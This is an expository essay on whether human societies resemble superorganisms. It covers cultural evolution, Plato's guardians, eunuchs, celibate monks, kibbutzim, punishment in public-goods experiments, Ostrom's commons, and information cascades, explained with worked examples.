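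In *The Superorganism Account of Human Sociality* (2012), Selin Kesebir sees some basic features of a superorganism in human society, such as well-developed ways to act as a unit and settle conflicts, according to Waring and Wood's *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*. But she thinks the metaphor is imperfect, because people change groups and have more than one group identity.

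Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain* compares society to slime moulds and sponges, whose cells can live either alone or together, and says that people are much more independent than ants or cells. However, people depend on others for survival more than slime mould cells do. A slime mould amoeba can live for generations by itself, but few people would survive long without tools and knowledge from others.

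In *The economic origins of ultrasociality* (2016), John Gowdy and Lisi Krall attribute ultrasociality mainly to farming. By "ultrasocial" they mean having a full-time division of labour based on agriculture, as in human civilisations and colonies of leafcutter ants, which grow fungus on chewed leaves. They argue that in both cases farming led to huge populations and dominance over competitors but reduced the autonomy of individuals. Early farmers were often less healthy than foragers, yet farming societies spread over most of the world. Gowdy and Krall think this happened because selection favoured the more productive groups at the expense of their members. They claim only that humans may have started to become like ants in a colony.

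Krasnow objects that natural selection works on reproduction, not on quality of life. If a farmer with bad teeth raised six children while a healthy forager raised three, selection favoured the farmer as an individual, so poor health is not evidence of selection between groups. He also argues that before anyone farmed, people had the social abilities that large societies need, such as spotting free riders, forming alliances and recognising a fair trade. Psychologists have found these abilities in every kind of society where they have looked.

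Early farmers may not have worked for the group at all, according to another commentary on the same article. Even at Çatalhöyük, a very large Stone Age settlement in what is now Turkey, households farmed small plots and stored most of their produce privately. These objections weaken the claim that groups overrode individuals when farming began, but competition between farming societies may still have shaped people's institutions later.

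If people became more like ants, their groups might work less well. Ainsworth, Baumeister and Vohs divide group activity into two steps in *Differentiation of individual selves facilitates group-level benefits of ultrasociality*. People first seek acceptance by showing how similar they are to others, then take on distinct roles that make them useful. The review found that groups generally do better when members remain distinct, are responsible for their own contributions and judge for themselves. When people blend into a group, they tend to put in less effort and fail to share what they know.

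An anaesthetist who notices that a patient's blood pressure is falling has to say so even if the surgeon wants to carry on. The surgical team benefits from her independent judgment, but it would also let her refuse an operation she thought unnecessary. Ainsworth and colleagues add that distinct roles reduce autonomy to some degree, because a group can more easily reward or punish people when it knows who did what.

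Whether we call society a superorganism depends on which standard we use. Human groups completely fail Gardner and Grafen's strict test, since their members differ genetically and compete to reproduce. Queller and Strassmann's standard requires high cooperation and low conflict, and many human groups are cooperative enough to meet it, but few have little enough conflict.

### Culture as a possible evolutionary transition

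A more ambitious theory is that humans are becoming parts of a larger individual, as cells once became parts of bodies. Biologists typically require that the parts in such a transition lose the ability to reproduce outside the larger unit, and that they have so little conflict among them that the larger unit counts as an individual itself.

*Multilevel Selection Theory and Major Evolutionary Transitions* describes human evolution as a likely transition of this kind. ProSocial World agrees but calls the transition incomplete, because selection still occurs within groups. The biologist Stephen Stearns titled a 2007 paper *Are We Stalled Part Way Through a Major Evolutionary Transition*. According to Waring and Wood, he argued that migration makes groups genetically more alike, while trade makes them depend on each other. Both make it harder for selection to favour one group over another.

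Waring and Wood reply that the transition is still going on because culture is driving it. They had reviewed the evidence in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021), and they published the full theory in the journal *BioScience* in 2025. Their starting point is that culture can change faster than genes. They use an equation from animal breeding:

change per year = *h*² × *S* / *G*.

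Here *S* is how far the individuals that others inherit or learn from differ from the average, *h*² is the share of that difference that gets passed on, and *G* is the length of a generation in years. Suppose the farmers whom others copy plant seed 2 cm deeper than average, and learners pick up half the difference. If people copy each other every year, the average depth increases by 0.5 × 2 / 1 = 1 cm a year. If planting depth were genetic and a generation took 25 years, it would increase by only 0.04 cm a year.

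They next claim that culture favours traits that help groups. People tend to conform to those around them and to mark their group membership by speech or dress, so groups can stay culturally different even when they intermarry. In 2009, Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared neighbouring countries and found that differences between countries accounted for about 8% of the variation in people's answers to a survey of values and about 0.5% of genetic variation. If we read *r* as the share of variation between groups, as Frank does, a habit that people learn from their group could spread despite harming those who have it if others in the group gained more than about 12 times what they lost. For a genetic tendency, the gain would have to be about 200 times the loss.

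Those figures show why selection between large groups is more plausible for culture than for genes, but not that it is common. In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, published by Edge, the psychologist Steven Pinker complains that people use "group selection" for many things, including any competition between groups. An empire may win by growing larger and richer, but if it leaves no copies of itself, this is not natural selection in the usual sense.

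Waring and Wood describe three stages. First, genes for learning from others spread. Then genes and culture evolve together, as when dairy farming led to the spread of genes that let adults digest milk. Finally, culture solves problems before genes can respond. For example, surgeons can deliver a baby who is too large for the mother's pelvis, so selection no longer removes the genes responsible, and later generations depend more on surgeons. Waring and Wood estimate that humans have recently entered this third stage but are far from completing the transition.

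They propose two measures of progress. The first is culture's share of the differences in people's traits that come from either culture or genes. The second is the share of the variation in reproductive success that comes from differences between groups. If the variance in how many children people raise were 2, and differences between groups accounted for 0.5 of that 2, the second measure would be 0.25. In a completed transition, both would approach 1.

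Neither measure shows whether people share their group's goals. The first could rise because people used culture to pursue their own ends. The second could rise because some countries have more malaria than others, even if people there cooperated no better.

Birth rates fall as societies become richer and better educated, which Waring and Wood call perhaps the strongest evidence that culture is overriding genes. The fall suggests that people's goals can depart from their reproductive interests on a huge scale. But a couple who have one child so that both can have careers are not necessarily serving their society. Many governments worry about low birth rates and pay people to have more children, usually with modest results. In those countries, birth rates have diverged from what the group's leaders want as well as from what would spread the parents' genes.

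The theory makes testable predictions. Waring and Wood expect groups to gain more control over reproduction and child-rearing, people to identify less with their families and more with cultural groups, and groups to become more distinct from each other. It would count against these predictions if the share of variation in reproductive success explained by group membership fell over several generations, or if cultures everywhere became much the same.

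Other results would be harder to interpret. Stearns and Kesebir treat a weakening link between genes and culture as a sign that the transition has stalled, but Waring and Wood treat it as a sign of progress, because their theory predicts that the link first strengthens and then weakens. Waring and Wood also say it is hard to predict which kind of group will come to matter most, so if nations became less important, a supporter of the theory could say that companies or religions were taking their place. Nobody has yet tracked the two measures over time, and Waring and Wood accept that genes still have an overwhelmingly large influence on human traits.

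Human groups do not yet meet the two usual conditions. People often need a hospital to have children safely, but they can give birth in another country. Conflict within groups is also common. Waring and Wood imagine that norms, laws and medical institutions might one day control individual reproduction, somewhat as a body separates its germline from the rest of its cells. Even then, a woman who needed a state clinic to have a child could vote against the government that ran it.

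## How human groups bring members into line: restricting family and punishing defection

Some human groups have tried to secure their members' loyalty by separating them from their families or preventing them from having any. More often, groups leave families alone and penalise people who do not do their share. The first method resembles worker sterility and the second the policing of eggs in a beehive, but neither works on people quite as it does on insects.

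### Plato's guardians

In book 5 of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates describes an ideal city. Its rulers and soldiers, called guardians, live and eat together and own no houses, land or other property. They also have no families of their own. The rulers pair men and women at festivals, and officials take the babies to a communal nursery. Mothers go there to nurse, but the officials use "every device" to stop a woman from recognising her own child. A man treats every child born in the seventh or tenth month after his pairing as his son or daughter.

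Plato wanted the city to be as united as a single body. He thought its guardians should share each other's joys and griefs, just as the whole person feels the pain of a hurt finger. In his view, cities split because citizens call different things "mine", as when a man takes whatever he can get back to his own house and children. Guardians without property or known children would have little to sue each other over, and a young man would hesitate to hit an older one who might be his father.

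Plato's guardians still reproduce. The women bear children between the ages of 20 and 40, and the men who fight best get extra chances to father them, but parents do not know which children are theirs. The scheme is therefore less like worker sterility than like the way ant workers feed full sisters and half-sisters alike because they cannot tell them apart. A guardian still has a reproductive interest in his own child, but he cannot act on it without knowing which child that is.

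Keeping the guardians in ignorance takes careful management. Socrates compares the pairings to the breeding of hounds, and in Paul Shorey's translation he speaks of "the herd of guardians". The rulers rig the lots that decide who mates, so that the men who lose out blame chance. They secretly dispose of the children of inferior parents. Socrates accepts that this requires frequent deception, which he likens to medicine. But the rulers who rig the lots know who slept with whom, so they would struggle to share the ignorance that is supposed to unite everyone else.

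Plato's student Aristotle, in book 2 of the *Politics*, doubted that the plan would work or that its aim was good. He thought people take least care of what they share with the most others, because each expects somebody else to do the work. If a thousand men shared a thousand sons, he argued, they would all neglect all the boys. He thought it better to be someone's real cousin than a son under Plato's plan. In modern terms, if any of 500 unrelated men is equally likely to be a child's father, each man's expected relatedness to the child is 1/2 × 1/500, or 0.001.

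Plato could reply that paid nurses would look after the children. But Aristotle also argued that affection would become "watery", like a little sweet wine in a lot of water. This is a more serious problem for Plato, because he relied on family feeling to unite the guardians. Parentage would not stay secret either, because children look like their parents. Aristotle had read of a Libyan people who shared wives and assigned each child to a father by resemblance.

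His more basic objection was that a city needs different kinds of people. A city that became as united as a single person would no longer be a city, just as a harmony reduced to one note is no longer a harmony. He blamed lawsuits and flattery on human wickedness rather than private property, and noticed that people who own things in common quarrel more than those who do not.

Aristotle suggested that holding families in common would suit the farmers better than the guardians, because subjects with weak ties to one another will obey and not rebel. Breaking up families might therefore make people easier to rule without making them more devoted to the city.

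### Eunuchs in government

Rulers in China, Byzantium and the Ottoman Empire, among other places, employed eunuchs (castrated men) in their palaces. Eunuchs could guard the women's quarters without the risk of fathering children who would be taken for the ruler's heirs. Many also became officials. A eunuch had no sons to inherit his position, and in Byzantium custom barred him from the throne, so a ruler could hope that the eunuch would depend entirely on him.

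Restricting family sometimes worked. The emperor Justinian gave the eunuch Narses a large army to reconquer Italy, and Narses defeated the Goths there in 552. A general who was not a eunuch might have used such an army to make himself emperor, as several Byzantine generals did.

Eunuchs could still favour their relatives, however. In the eleventh century, the Byzantine court official John the Orphanotrophos could not become emperor because he was a eunuch, so he helped to put his brother on the throne as Michael IV. When Michael was dying, John arranged for their nephew to succeed him as Michael V, although the new emperor soon sent John into exile. By Hamilton's rule, a man who cannot have children may still gain by helping a brother (relatedness 1/2) or a nephew (1/4), much as a sterile *Formica* worker can gain by favouring her sisters.

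Eunuchs could also found families without passing on any genes. From 135 AD, the Han court in China let them leave their titles to adopted sons. One powerful eunuch, Cao Teng, adopted a boy whose son, the warlord Cao Cao, took control of much of the empire. Cao Cao's heir ended the Han dynasty in 220. Under the Tang dynasty, centuries later, eunuchs commanded the palace army and chose several emperors.

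Castration prevents a man from having children, but it does not change the evolutionary history that shaped his motives. Ant workers descend from countless generations of queens whose sterile daughters helped them reproduce, whereas a eunuch descends from men and women who had children and competed for rank. He may want wealth and honour as much as anyone else at court. Hobbes's explanation of why people quarrel applies fully to him, because it never mentioned reproduction.

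### Monks and their brothers

Celibacy seems to remove the private interest more gently, since a monk can at least in principle choose it. But he still has relatives, and the word "nepotism" comes from the favours that popes gave their nephews. Some anthropologists argue that celibacy can even serve the monk's family.

In *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (2022), Micheletti, Ge and colleagues studied Amdo Tibetans who farm and herd yaks and sheep in Gansu province, western China. Until recently, parents there often sent a son to a Buddhist monastery when he was between seven and ten years old. They rarely sent the eldest, who generally inherited the household. The team surveyed 530 households in 21 villages, which had 268 living monks between them.

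Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were all laymen, and about as many as men with no brothers. This suggests that a monk helps his brothers mainly by not competing with them for the family's land and animals. Women married to a monk's brother had their first child about 1.3 years earlier than other women. Men with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as men without one.

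The researchers also modelled when selection would favour celibacy. It never does if a monk only refrains from having children, because any man in the area, related or not, might take the place he leaves. Selection can favour celibacy only if it gives the monk's own brothers an advantage. Even then, parents and sons should disagree about it. Parents are equally related to all their sons, so they gain whenever the other sons' extra children outnumber those the monk gives up. If men all move elsewhere to marry, the monk himself gains only when his full brothers have more than twice as many extra children as he gives up, because he is half as closely related to their children as he would be to his own. The model therefore predicts more monks when parents decide, as they did in these villages.

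Von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, pointed out that parents gain grandchildren from a son's celibacy only if his brothers' extra children outnumber the children he would have had. If one of two sons becomes a monk and the other has 1.75 times the usual number of children, the parents have fewer grandchildren than if both had married and had the usual number. They also argued that the comparison of grandchildren was unfair because it included fathers with only one son, who would rarely have sent him to a monastery. A published correction confirmed that the comparison group was all fathers without a monk son, whether or not they had other sons.

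The reply by Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023), *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models*, compared only fathers with at least two sons. The 140 with a monk son had an estimated 1.14 times as many grandchildren as the 96 without, with a plausible range of 0.86 to 1.51. In families with exactly two sons, first-born men whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as those whose brother was not.

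The authors argue that this figure need not reach 2, because younger brothers who do not become monks have few children anyway. They report averages of 1.08 children for first-born men and 0.45 for younger brothers. Two lay sons would therefore give their parents about 1.5 grandchildren, while one lay son with a monk brother would give them about 1.7 (1.59 × 1.08). But the sample included men as young as 17, and the younger brothers had less time to start a family. If they eventually had as many children as the first-born, two lay sons would produce about 2.2 grandchildren.

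The data therefore show that monks' brothers have more children, but not that the parents end up with more grandchildren. As the paper notes, its model predicts no difference between fathers once the number of monks has stabilised. This makes the theory harder to test, because both a gain and no difference would fit it, and only a clear loss would count against it.

Broader evidence gives the theory some support. *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* (Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace, 2026) compared 352 societies and found religious celibacy mainly where marriage is monogamous and people inherit wealth, especially land. Male celibacy was relatively more common where the groom's family pays for the marriage, as expected if parents were trying to avoid the cost of marrying off too many sons. But the overall link with costly marriages was weak, and the pattern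 came mostly from Buddhist and Christian societies. *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality* reports that older Amdo Tibetans were less likely to die over seven years if there was a monk in their household, although families that could spare a son may have been better off to begin with.

The theory does not require parents to think about grandchildren when they send a boy to a monastery. Some hope to gain religious merit, some have promised a sick son to the monastery if he recovers, and others cannot afford to feed him. If the theory is right, a monastery full of childless men can still serve the reproductive interests of the families that sent them. In the model, selection never favours celibacy for the good of the wider group.

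### Equal shares on the kibbutz

Aristotle remarked that it would help to see a city like Plato's being built. The Israeli kibbutzim, the first of which dates from 1910, are about as close as anyone has come to building one on a large scale with volunteers. Members owned almost everything in common and received equal shares whatever work they did. In most kibbutzim, the children slept in separate children's houses and spent only a few hours a day with their parents.

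Unlike Plato's guardians, kibbutz members chose their own partners, and everyone knew whose child was whose. The founders hoped that communal child-rearing would free women from housework and make children loyal to the whole community. But parents increasingly wanted their children at home at night. Lionel Tiger and Joseph Shepher, who studied kibbutz women in the 1970s, reported that mothers in particular pressed for this. The last children's houses stopped keeping children overnight in the 1990s.

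Equal pay lasted longer. The economist Ran Abramitzky asked how it could survive when the most productive members could earn more elsewhere. He used census records to follow people who lived on kibbutzim in 1983 and found that the more educated and skilled were more likely to have left by 1995. People who joined from outside had usually earned less than average before joining.

Shared wealth helped kibbutzim keep their skilled members. An engineer who could earn 15,000 shekels a month in Tel Aviv might receive 10,000 as her equal share of the kibbutz's income. If she also has the use of a house, a swimming pool and other common property worth 6,000 a month, all of which she would lose by leaving, she is better off staying. If the kibbutz falls into debt and these benefits shrink to 2,000, she is better off leaving. Her departure reduces everyone else's share, which gives the next most productive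 member a reason to go.

Many kibbutzim fell into debt in the 1980s. Abramitzky found that richer kibbutzim and those in more ideological movements were more likely to keep equal sharing. Most kibbutzim have since introduced pay that depends on a member's work.

Equal sharing therefore gave people a reason to leave, as we would expect from the five-step argument. But it also lasted for most of a century in communities that anyone could leave. Members believed in what they were doing, and neighbours in a village of a few hundred people notice who is slacking. A skilled member who stayed because she believed in the kibbutz shared a goal with it, even though she could have been richer elsewhere.

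### A game in which contributing does not pay

It is hard to tell whether people on a kibbutz work because of their beliefs, their neighbours' opinion or amenities such as the swimming pool. Economists try to separate such motives in the laboratory with a public-goods game, which recreates the dilemma that the *Pristomyrmex* ants face when some of them do not work.

In a common version, each of four players gets 20 tokens, which they later exchange for money. They decide privately how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. For each token in the project, every player receives 0.4 tokens, including those who put in nothing. Suppose each player contributes either everything or nothing:

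| How many of the other three contribute | Player earns by contributing 20 | Player earns by contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

A player who cares only about money should contribute nothing, because that earns 12 tokens more in every row. But if all four players do this, they earn 20 tokens each instead of the 32 they could have had.

In most experiments, people start by contributing around half their tokens and then give less as the game is repeated. One explanation is that many people will contribute only if others do. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr found in 2001 that about half of their subjects were like this, while nearly a third gave nothing whatever the others gave. The first group then stop giving when they see the second group exploiting them. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West analysed 237 games and argued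 that the decline is better explained by people gradually learning which choices earn them the most.

### Paying to punish

In an experiment published in 2002, Fehr and Gächter let players of the game above punish each other. The 240 students played in groups that changed every round, so nobody met the same person twice. In some rounds, players could see what the others had contributed and pay to reduce another player's earnings. Each token spent on punishment cost its target three.

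If three players contribute all their tokens, the fourth gains 12 by keeping his 20. The others can cancel this gain by spending a total of four tokens, but each would prefer someone else to pay. A punisher who will never meet the free rider again gets nothing back for her money, so a player who cares only about money should never punish, and the threat of punishment should have no effect.

More than four in five players punished someone at least once, and most punishments were imposed by above-average contributors on below-average ones. In the last round with punishment, about three-quarters of players contributed at least 15 of their 20 tokens, while in the last round without it, about three-quarters contributed five or fewer. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, groups that stayed together and could punish ended up contributing nearly all their tokens.

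Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free riders. Ratnieks and Wenseleers suggest that such reactions evolved because our ancestors rarely dealt with anonymous people they would never meet again. Punishing a neighbour may harm the punisher at first but benefit him later if the neighbour behaves better. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People often reject small offers, although even a small amount is better than nothing, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers think this may have the same explanation.

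Human punishment differs from worker policing in bees in several ways. A bee that eats another worker's egg benefits her own relatives, while people punish on behalf of groups of strangers. Ratnieks and Wenseleers point out that coercion in insect colonies typically makes members more unequal, because it leaves reproduction to the queen, whereas human punishment often makes a group fairer. A student who has lost nine tokens can also choose differently in the next round, while restraint in worker bees took many generations to evolve.

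### When cooperators are the ones punished

Punishment is wasted when it falls on people who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, but kept each group together for ten rounds. In every city, players punished those who contributed less than they did. In some cities, players also often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which the researchers called antisocial punishment.

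Players rarely punished generous contributors in places such as Boston and Nottingham, but in Athens and Muscat they punished them nearly as much as free riders. With punishment available, students in Boston contributed an average of 18 tokens out of 20, while those in Athens contributed fewer than six. Groups tended to cooperate less in cities with more of this antisocial punishment.

Revenge probably explains some of this antisocial punishment. Players did not know who had punished them, but someone who had contributed little could guess that it was one of the high contributors. Other players may have disliked people who made them look mean. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where surveys found that people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. One group of students per city is limited evidence about a whole nation, and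 the study cannot show whether weak institutions cause this kind of punishment or result from it. It does show that letting people punish each other is not enough to bring members into line unless they also agree on who deserves punishment.

Even well-aimed punishment uses up resources. If three players each spend three tokens to punish a free rider, they lose 9 tokens and the free rider loses 27. The total of 36 is three-quarters of the 48 tokens the group would gain if everyone went from contributing nothing to contributing fully. In 2008, Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton found that groups that could punish earned no more than groups that could not over ten rounds, but earned more over 50. Once everyone expected punishment, people contributed and little punishment was needed.

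### Agreements without a sword

Participants in the games above could not make agreements because they were not allowed to talk. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, titled after a line from Hobbes, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested agreement and punishment separately.

Their game was about a common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a pasture. Ostrom, in *Reformulating the Commons*, explains that what one person takes from such a resource is no longer available to others, and that it is usually hard to keep people out. In the game, eight players repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one. The safe investment paid 5 per token. If the group put a total of *X* tokens into the shared one, it paid them

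23*X* − 0.25*X*²

between them, in proportion to what each had put in. The first tokens earn a lot, but each additional one reduces the return on all the others, as an extra boat does in a crowded bay.

The group does best at *X* = 36, where it earns 324 more than it would from putting the same tokens in the safe investment. But a player who adds a token gets all of its return and bears only part of the harm. If each player tries only to maximize their own earnings, *X* rises to 64 and the gain falls to 128, about 40% of the maximum.

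| What players with large endowments could do | Share of the maximum gain | After paying for fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | |
| Fine each other, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | |
| Talk before every round | 73% | |
| Talk once, then choose to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

A single discussion more than doubled the group's gain, and repeated discussion more than tripled it, even though nothing bound the players to their promises. If Hobbes was right, talking should have made no difference. The players used the time to work out the best total, agree on equal shares and scold whoever had broken the last agreement, although they did not know who it was. Fines without discussion were almost useless because players used them heavily, sometimes in revenge, and the cost cancelled most of the benefit.

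The groups that did best talked, agreed on a plan and voted to fine anyone who broke it. Players then broke the agreement only about 4% of the time, so the groups hardly needed the fines. This result comes from only a handful of groups, and those that voted for fines may have been more cooperative to start with. But it suggests that fines work much better when people have agreed on a plan, and that the people who make the agreement can enforce it themselves.

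Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach found in 2006 that people can also come to prefer such rules. In each of 30 rounds, their subjects chose between a group with punishment and a group without it. Only about a third chose the group with punishment at first. By the end more than nine in ten had joined it, because its members were earning more.

### Fishers who police each other

A group of eight students in a laboratory is very different from a society, but Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying people who relied on a shared resource for their living. *Covenants With and Without a Sword: Self-Enforcement is Possible*, an earlier version of the 1992 paper, notes that fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly organised themselves, watched each other and penalised those who broke their commitments.

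One of her examples in *Reflections on the Commons* is the fishery at Alanya, on the south coast of Turkey. By the early 1970s, its hundred or so fishers were fighting over the best places to set their nets. After about ten years of trial and error, they settled on a list of named fishing spots, spaced far enough apart that the nets would not interfere with each other. Every September they drew lots for the spots. Each boat then moved one spot east every day until January and one spot west every day until May, so everyone had the same chance at the migrating fish.

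The rules needed almost no extra enforcement because the fishers, like honeybees looking for worker-laid eggs, were already in the right place to catch a cheat. A fisher who took someone else's place at a good spot would soon meet its rightful user, who had good reason to get up early that day. The other fishers would support the rightful user because they wanted their own turns respected.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The villagers appointed an official to enforce it and let him keep half of the fines. He could coerce people, but the villagers who gave him that power could check how he used it.

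Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements tended to share several features. The users help to make the rules, the people who monitor them are users or answer to users, and a first offence brings only a small penalty. She also described failures, including Bodrum, further up the Turkish coast, where the fishers never agreed on rules as the number and variety of boats grew, and they overfished. Surviving cases are easier to find than failed ones, so her examples don't show how often self-government works, but they do show that it can.

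### How much coercion, and whose

Hobbes could reply that the experimenters' computer collected the fines, so no player could refuse to pay. The Alanya fishers worked under a national law that gave cooperatives authority over local arrangements, and the Turkish police would have intervened if a dispute over a fishing spot had turned violent. Villagers in Törbel did not have to defend their pasture against an army. Hobbes was mainly concerned with security from violence, and he thought a group had to be large to provide it. No experiment has tested whether a million people would keep the peace without a government.

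Agreements have some effect even without punishment, at least in small groups whose members can discuss a problem and see what happens next. Players who could talk but not punish one another still achieved nearly three-quarters of the possible gain, although Hobbes said that covenants without the sword have "no strength to secure a man at all".

Some coercion still seems useful in most groups. A minority of people will take advantage of others if they face no penalty, and many of the rest stop cooperating once they notice. The amount of coercion needed can be small. In the laboratory, four tokens' worth of punishment removed the gain from free riding, and the threat alone was often enough. The groups that fined each other without talking showed that more punishment is not necessarily better.

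Whether coercion needs a ruler depends largely on how easily members can see what others are doing. In a bay with a hundred boats, members can watch each other and enforce the rules themselves. Where they can't, as with taxes in a large country, they have to appoint someone to do it. Unlike Hobbes's sovereign, that person can be bound by the same rules as everyone else. In Törbel, the official who could fine a man for grazing an extra cow was a villager whose own cows had to keep to the limit.

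## Copying the crowd: why herd behaviour occurs among agents with the same goal

Patients waiting for a transplant sometimes refuse a good kidney because patients ahead of them in the queue refused it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives this as one of many examples of people relying on each other's choices. The patients all want a working kidney, and nobody punishes them for accepting one. Each assumes that the others had a good reason to refuse. Coercion, the other kind of herding, is meant for people who would gain by going their own way at the group's expense, so it would serve no purpose here.

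### Hikers at a fork

In 1992, two papers independently showed how sensible people can copy each other into a mistake. The economist Abhijit Banerjee wrote one, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch wrote the other, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In the simplest version of their theory, people choose between two options one after another.

Suppose hikers heading to the same hut reach a fork one at a time. The left and right paths are equally likely to be the correct one. Each hiker vaguely remembers the map, and such memories are right two times in three. He can also see which way everyone before him went, but he can't ask them why.

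The first hiker follows his memory. If he goes left, the second hiker knows that the first remembered left. If she remembers left too, she goes left. If she remembers right, the two memories cancel out, so she tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two hikers both went left and the third remembers right. The first hiker's choice makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour of left. The second hiker's choice is weaker evidence, because she might have tossed a coin. She would go left with probability 5/6 if left were correct and 2/3 if right were correct, so her choice multiplies the odds by 5/4. The third hiker's memory halves the odds. They are now 2 × 5/4 × 1/2, or 5 to 4 in favour of left, so he should ignore his memory and go left.

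The fourth hiker can work out that the third would have gone left in any case, so she learns nothing from his choice. She is in the same position as he was, and so is everyone after her. The thousandth hiker sees 999 sets of footprints on the left-hand path, but together they are weaker evidence than two people's memories would be. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade, in which each person does best to follow those ahead, whatever their own information suggests.

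If left is correct, the first two hikers both go left with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9, which starts a correct cascade. They both go right with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, which starts a wrong one. They split with probability 2/9, in which case their choices cancel out and the third hiker starts afresh. Since every new pair faces the same odds, correct cascades outnumber wrong ones by 5 to 2, and about 29% of groups end up on the wrong path. Cascades also start quickly, with only about a 1 in 1,800 chance that none has begun after ten hikers.

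The group therefore does only slightly better than a lone hiker, who gets lost 33% of the time. It would do much better if people decided independently and then compared their choices.

| Each person's own information is right | The crowd ends up right when people choose in turn | A majority of 11 people is right when they choose without looking |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 75% |
| 67% | 71% | 88% |
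| 75% | 81% | 97% |
| 90% | 94% | over 99% |

The chance order in which hikers arrive can decide which way they all go. If the first two remember left and the next two remember right, everyone goes left, but everyone would go right if the same four people arrived in the opposite order.

In Banerjee's model, people choose from a continuous range of options, and only the exact right one earns a reward. This is like guessing where along a road someone has buried a box. Digging where an earlier person dug might succeed, but digging slightly to one side almost certainly won't, so people may copy the exact spot even if it is wrong.

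People can all behave the same way without ignoring what they know. If the hikers could read each other's memories, they would also all take the same path, but that path would almost certainly lead to the hut.

### Whether the hikers really share a goal

The hikers' interests differ in one respect. If the third hiker followed his own memory, his chance of reaching the hut would fall from 5/9 to 4/9, but his footprints would give useful information to everyone behind him. He ignores this benefit because he only wants to reach the hut himself. Hikers who cared about the whole group would rely on their own memories for longer and copy others only on better evidence.

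Still, this is very different from the conflict in a public-goods game, where a free rider gains when others contribute and he does not. The hiker gains nothing when the people behind him get lost, and he would lose nothing by shouting back what he remembers. He only needs a way to tell them, not the change in incentives that a free rider would need.

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, tested how much incentives matter by repeating an earlier cascade experiment and adding two new ways of paying players. Substantial cascades formed when players earned money for agreeing with the others. When players earned money if the majority was right, early players had a reason to reveal their own information, and they followed it more often.

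### What people do in the laboratory

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) reported the original experiment. The researchers secretly chose one of two urns. One held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one marked *a* and two marked *b*. Each player privately saw one ball drawn from the chosen urn, so this information was right two times in three, as in the hikers' case. The players then announced in turn which urn they thought it was, and earned money if they were right. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses made one possible.

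Later research found that people copy less than the model predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 such experiments and found that the average player went against her own information only if the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, when anything better than even odds should have been enough. An earlier version of the paper reports that when following others was the better choice, players earned only 53% of what they could have. The test may exaggerate their mistakes, because it uses the data to estimate some odds that the players already knew.

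*Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018) reports that a second pooled analysis also found that cascades eventually form but that people need a strong incentive to follow others.

This stubbornness costs the individual some money but can help the group. Suppose a hiker whose memory conflicts with the evidence from earlier choices always trusts her memory when the odds are even, instead of tossing a coin. She loses nothing, and later hikers can tell from her choice exactly what she remembers. If every hiker did this, the share of groups that end up on the wrong path would fall from 29% to 20%. In their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues make a similar point about overconfident people, who help those after them by relying too much on their own judgement.

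People can also copy too much. In March and Ziegelmeyer's first experiment, seven players guessed publicly in turn, each with information that was right 67% of the time. Other players saw these guesses but kept their own private. Some of them had better information, which was right 86% of the time, or odds of 6 to 1. A run of public guesses never gave more evidence than two of the public players' signals, or odds of about 4 to 1, so the well-informed players should always have followed their own information. But when public guesses that contradicted their information outnumbered those that agreed with it by at least four, the average well-informed player followed the crowd. These players would have earned more if they had never seen the others' guesses.

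The well-informed players seem to have treated each guess as new evidence. Four independent signals would have given odds of 16 to 1, enough to outweigh 6 to 1. To check this, March and Ziegelmeyer ran a version in which computers made the public guesses and the players knew that the computers reasoned perfectly. The well-informed players followed the crowd even more.

Players whose own information was right only 57% of the time made the opposite mistake. They followed a single contrary guess only slightly more often than their own information, although following it paid considerably better. In the first experiment, about a third of players learned well from others, a third copied too much and a third copied too little.

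### What prevents or breaks a cascade

People may also behave alike because others punish nonconformists, because they enjoy fitting in, or because they benefit from doing what everyone else does, such as driving on the same side of the road. In these cases, conformity gets stronger as more people join, but a cascade does not, because later members add no evidence. A small amount of new information can therefore break a cascade even if millions have joined.

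Suppose that all the hikers have been going left and someone puts up a sign pointing right, which everyone knows is no more reliable than one person's memory. The earlier choices put the odds at 5 to 2 in favour of left, and the sign reduces them to 5 to 4. The next hiker who remembers the route going right will now go right. Bikhchandani and colleagues simulated groups of 1,000 people whose own information was correct 75% of the time. The share of groups that ended up in a correct cascade was 81% without public information, 86% with an average of one public signal per group, and 98% with an average of ten.

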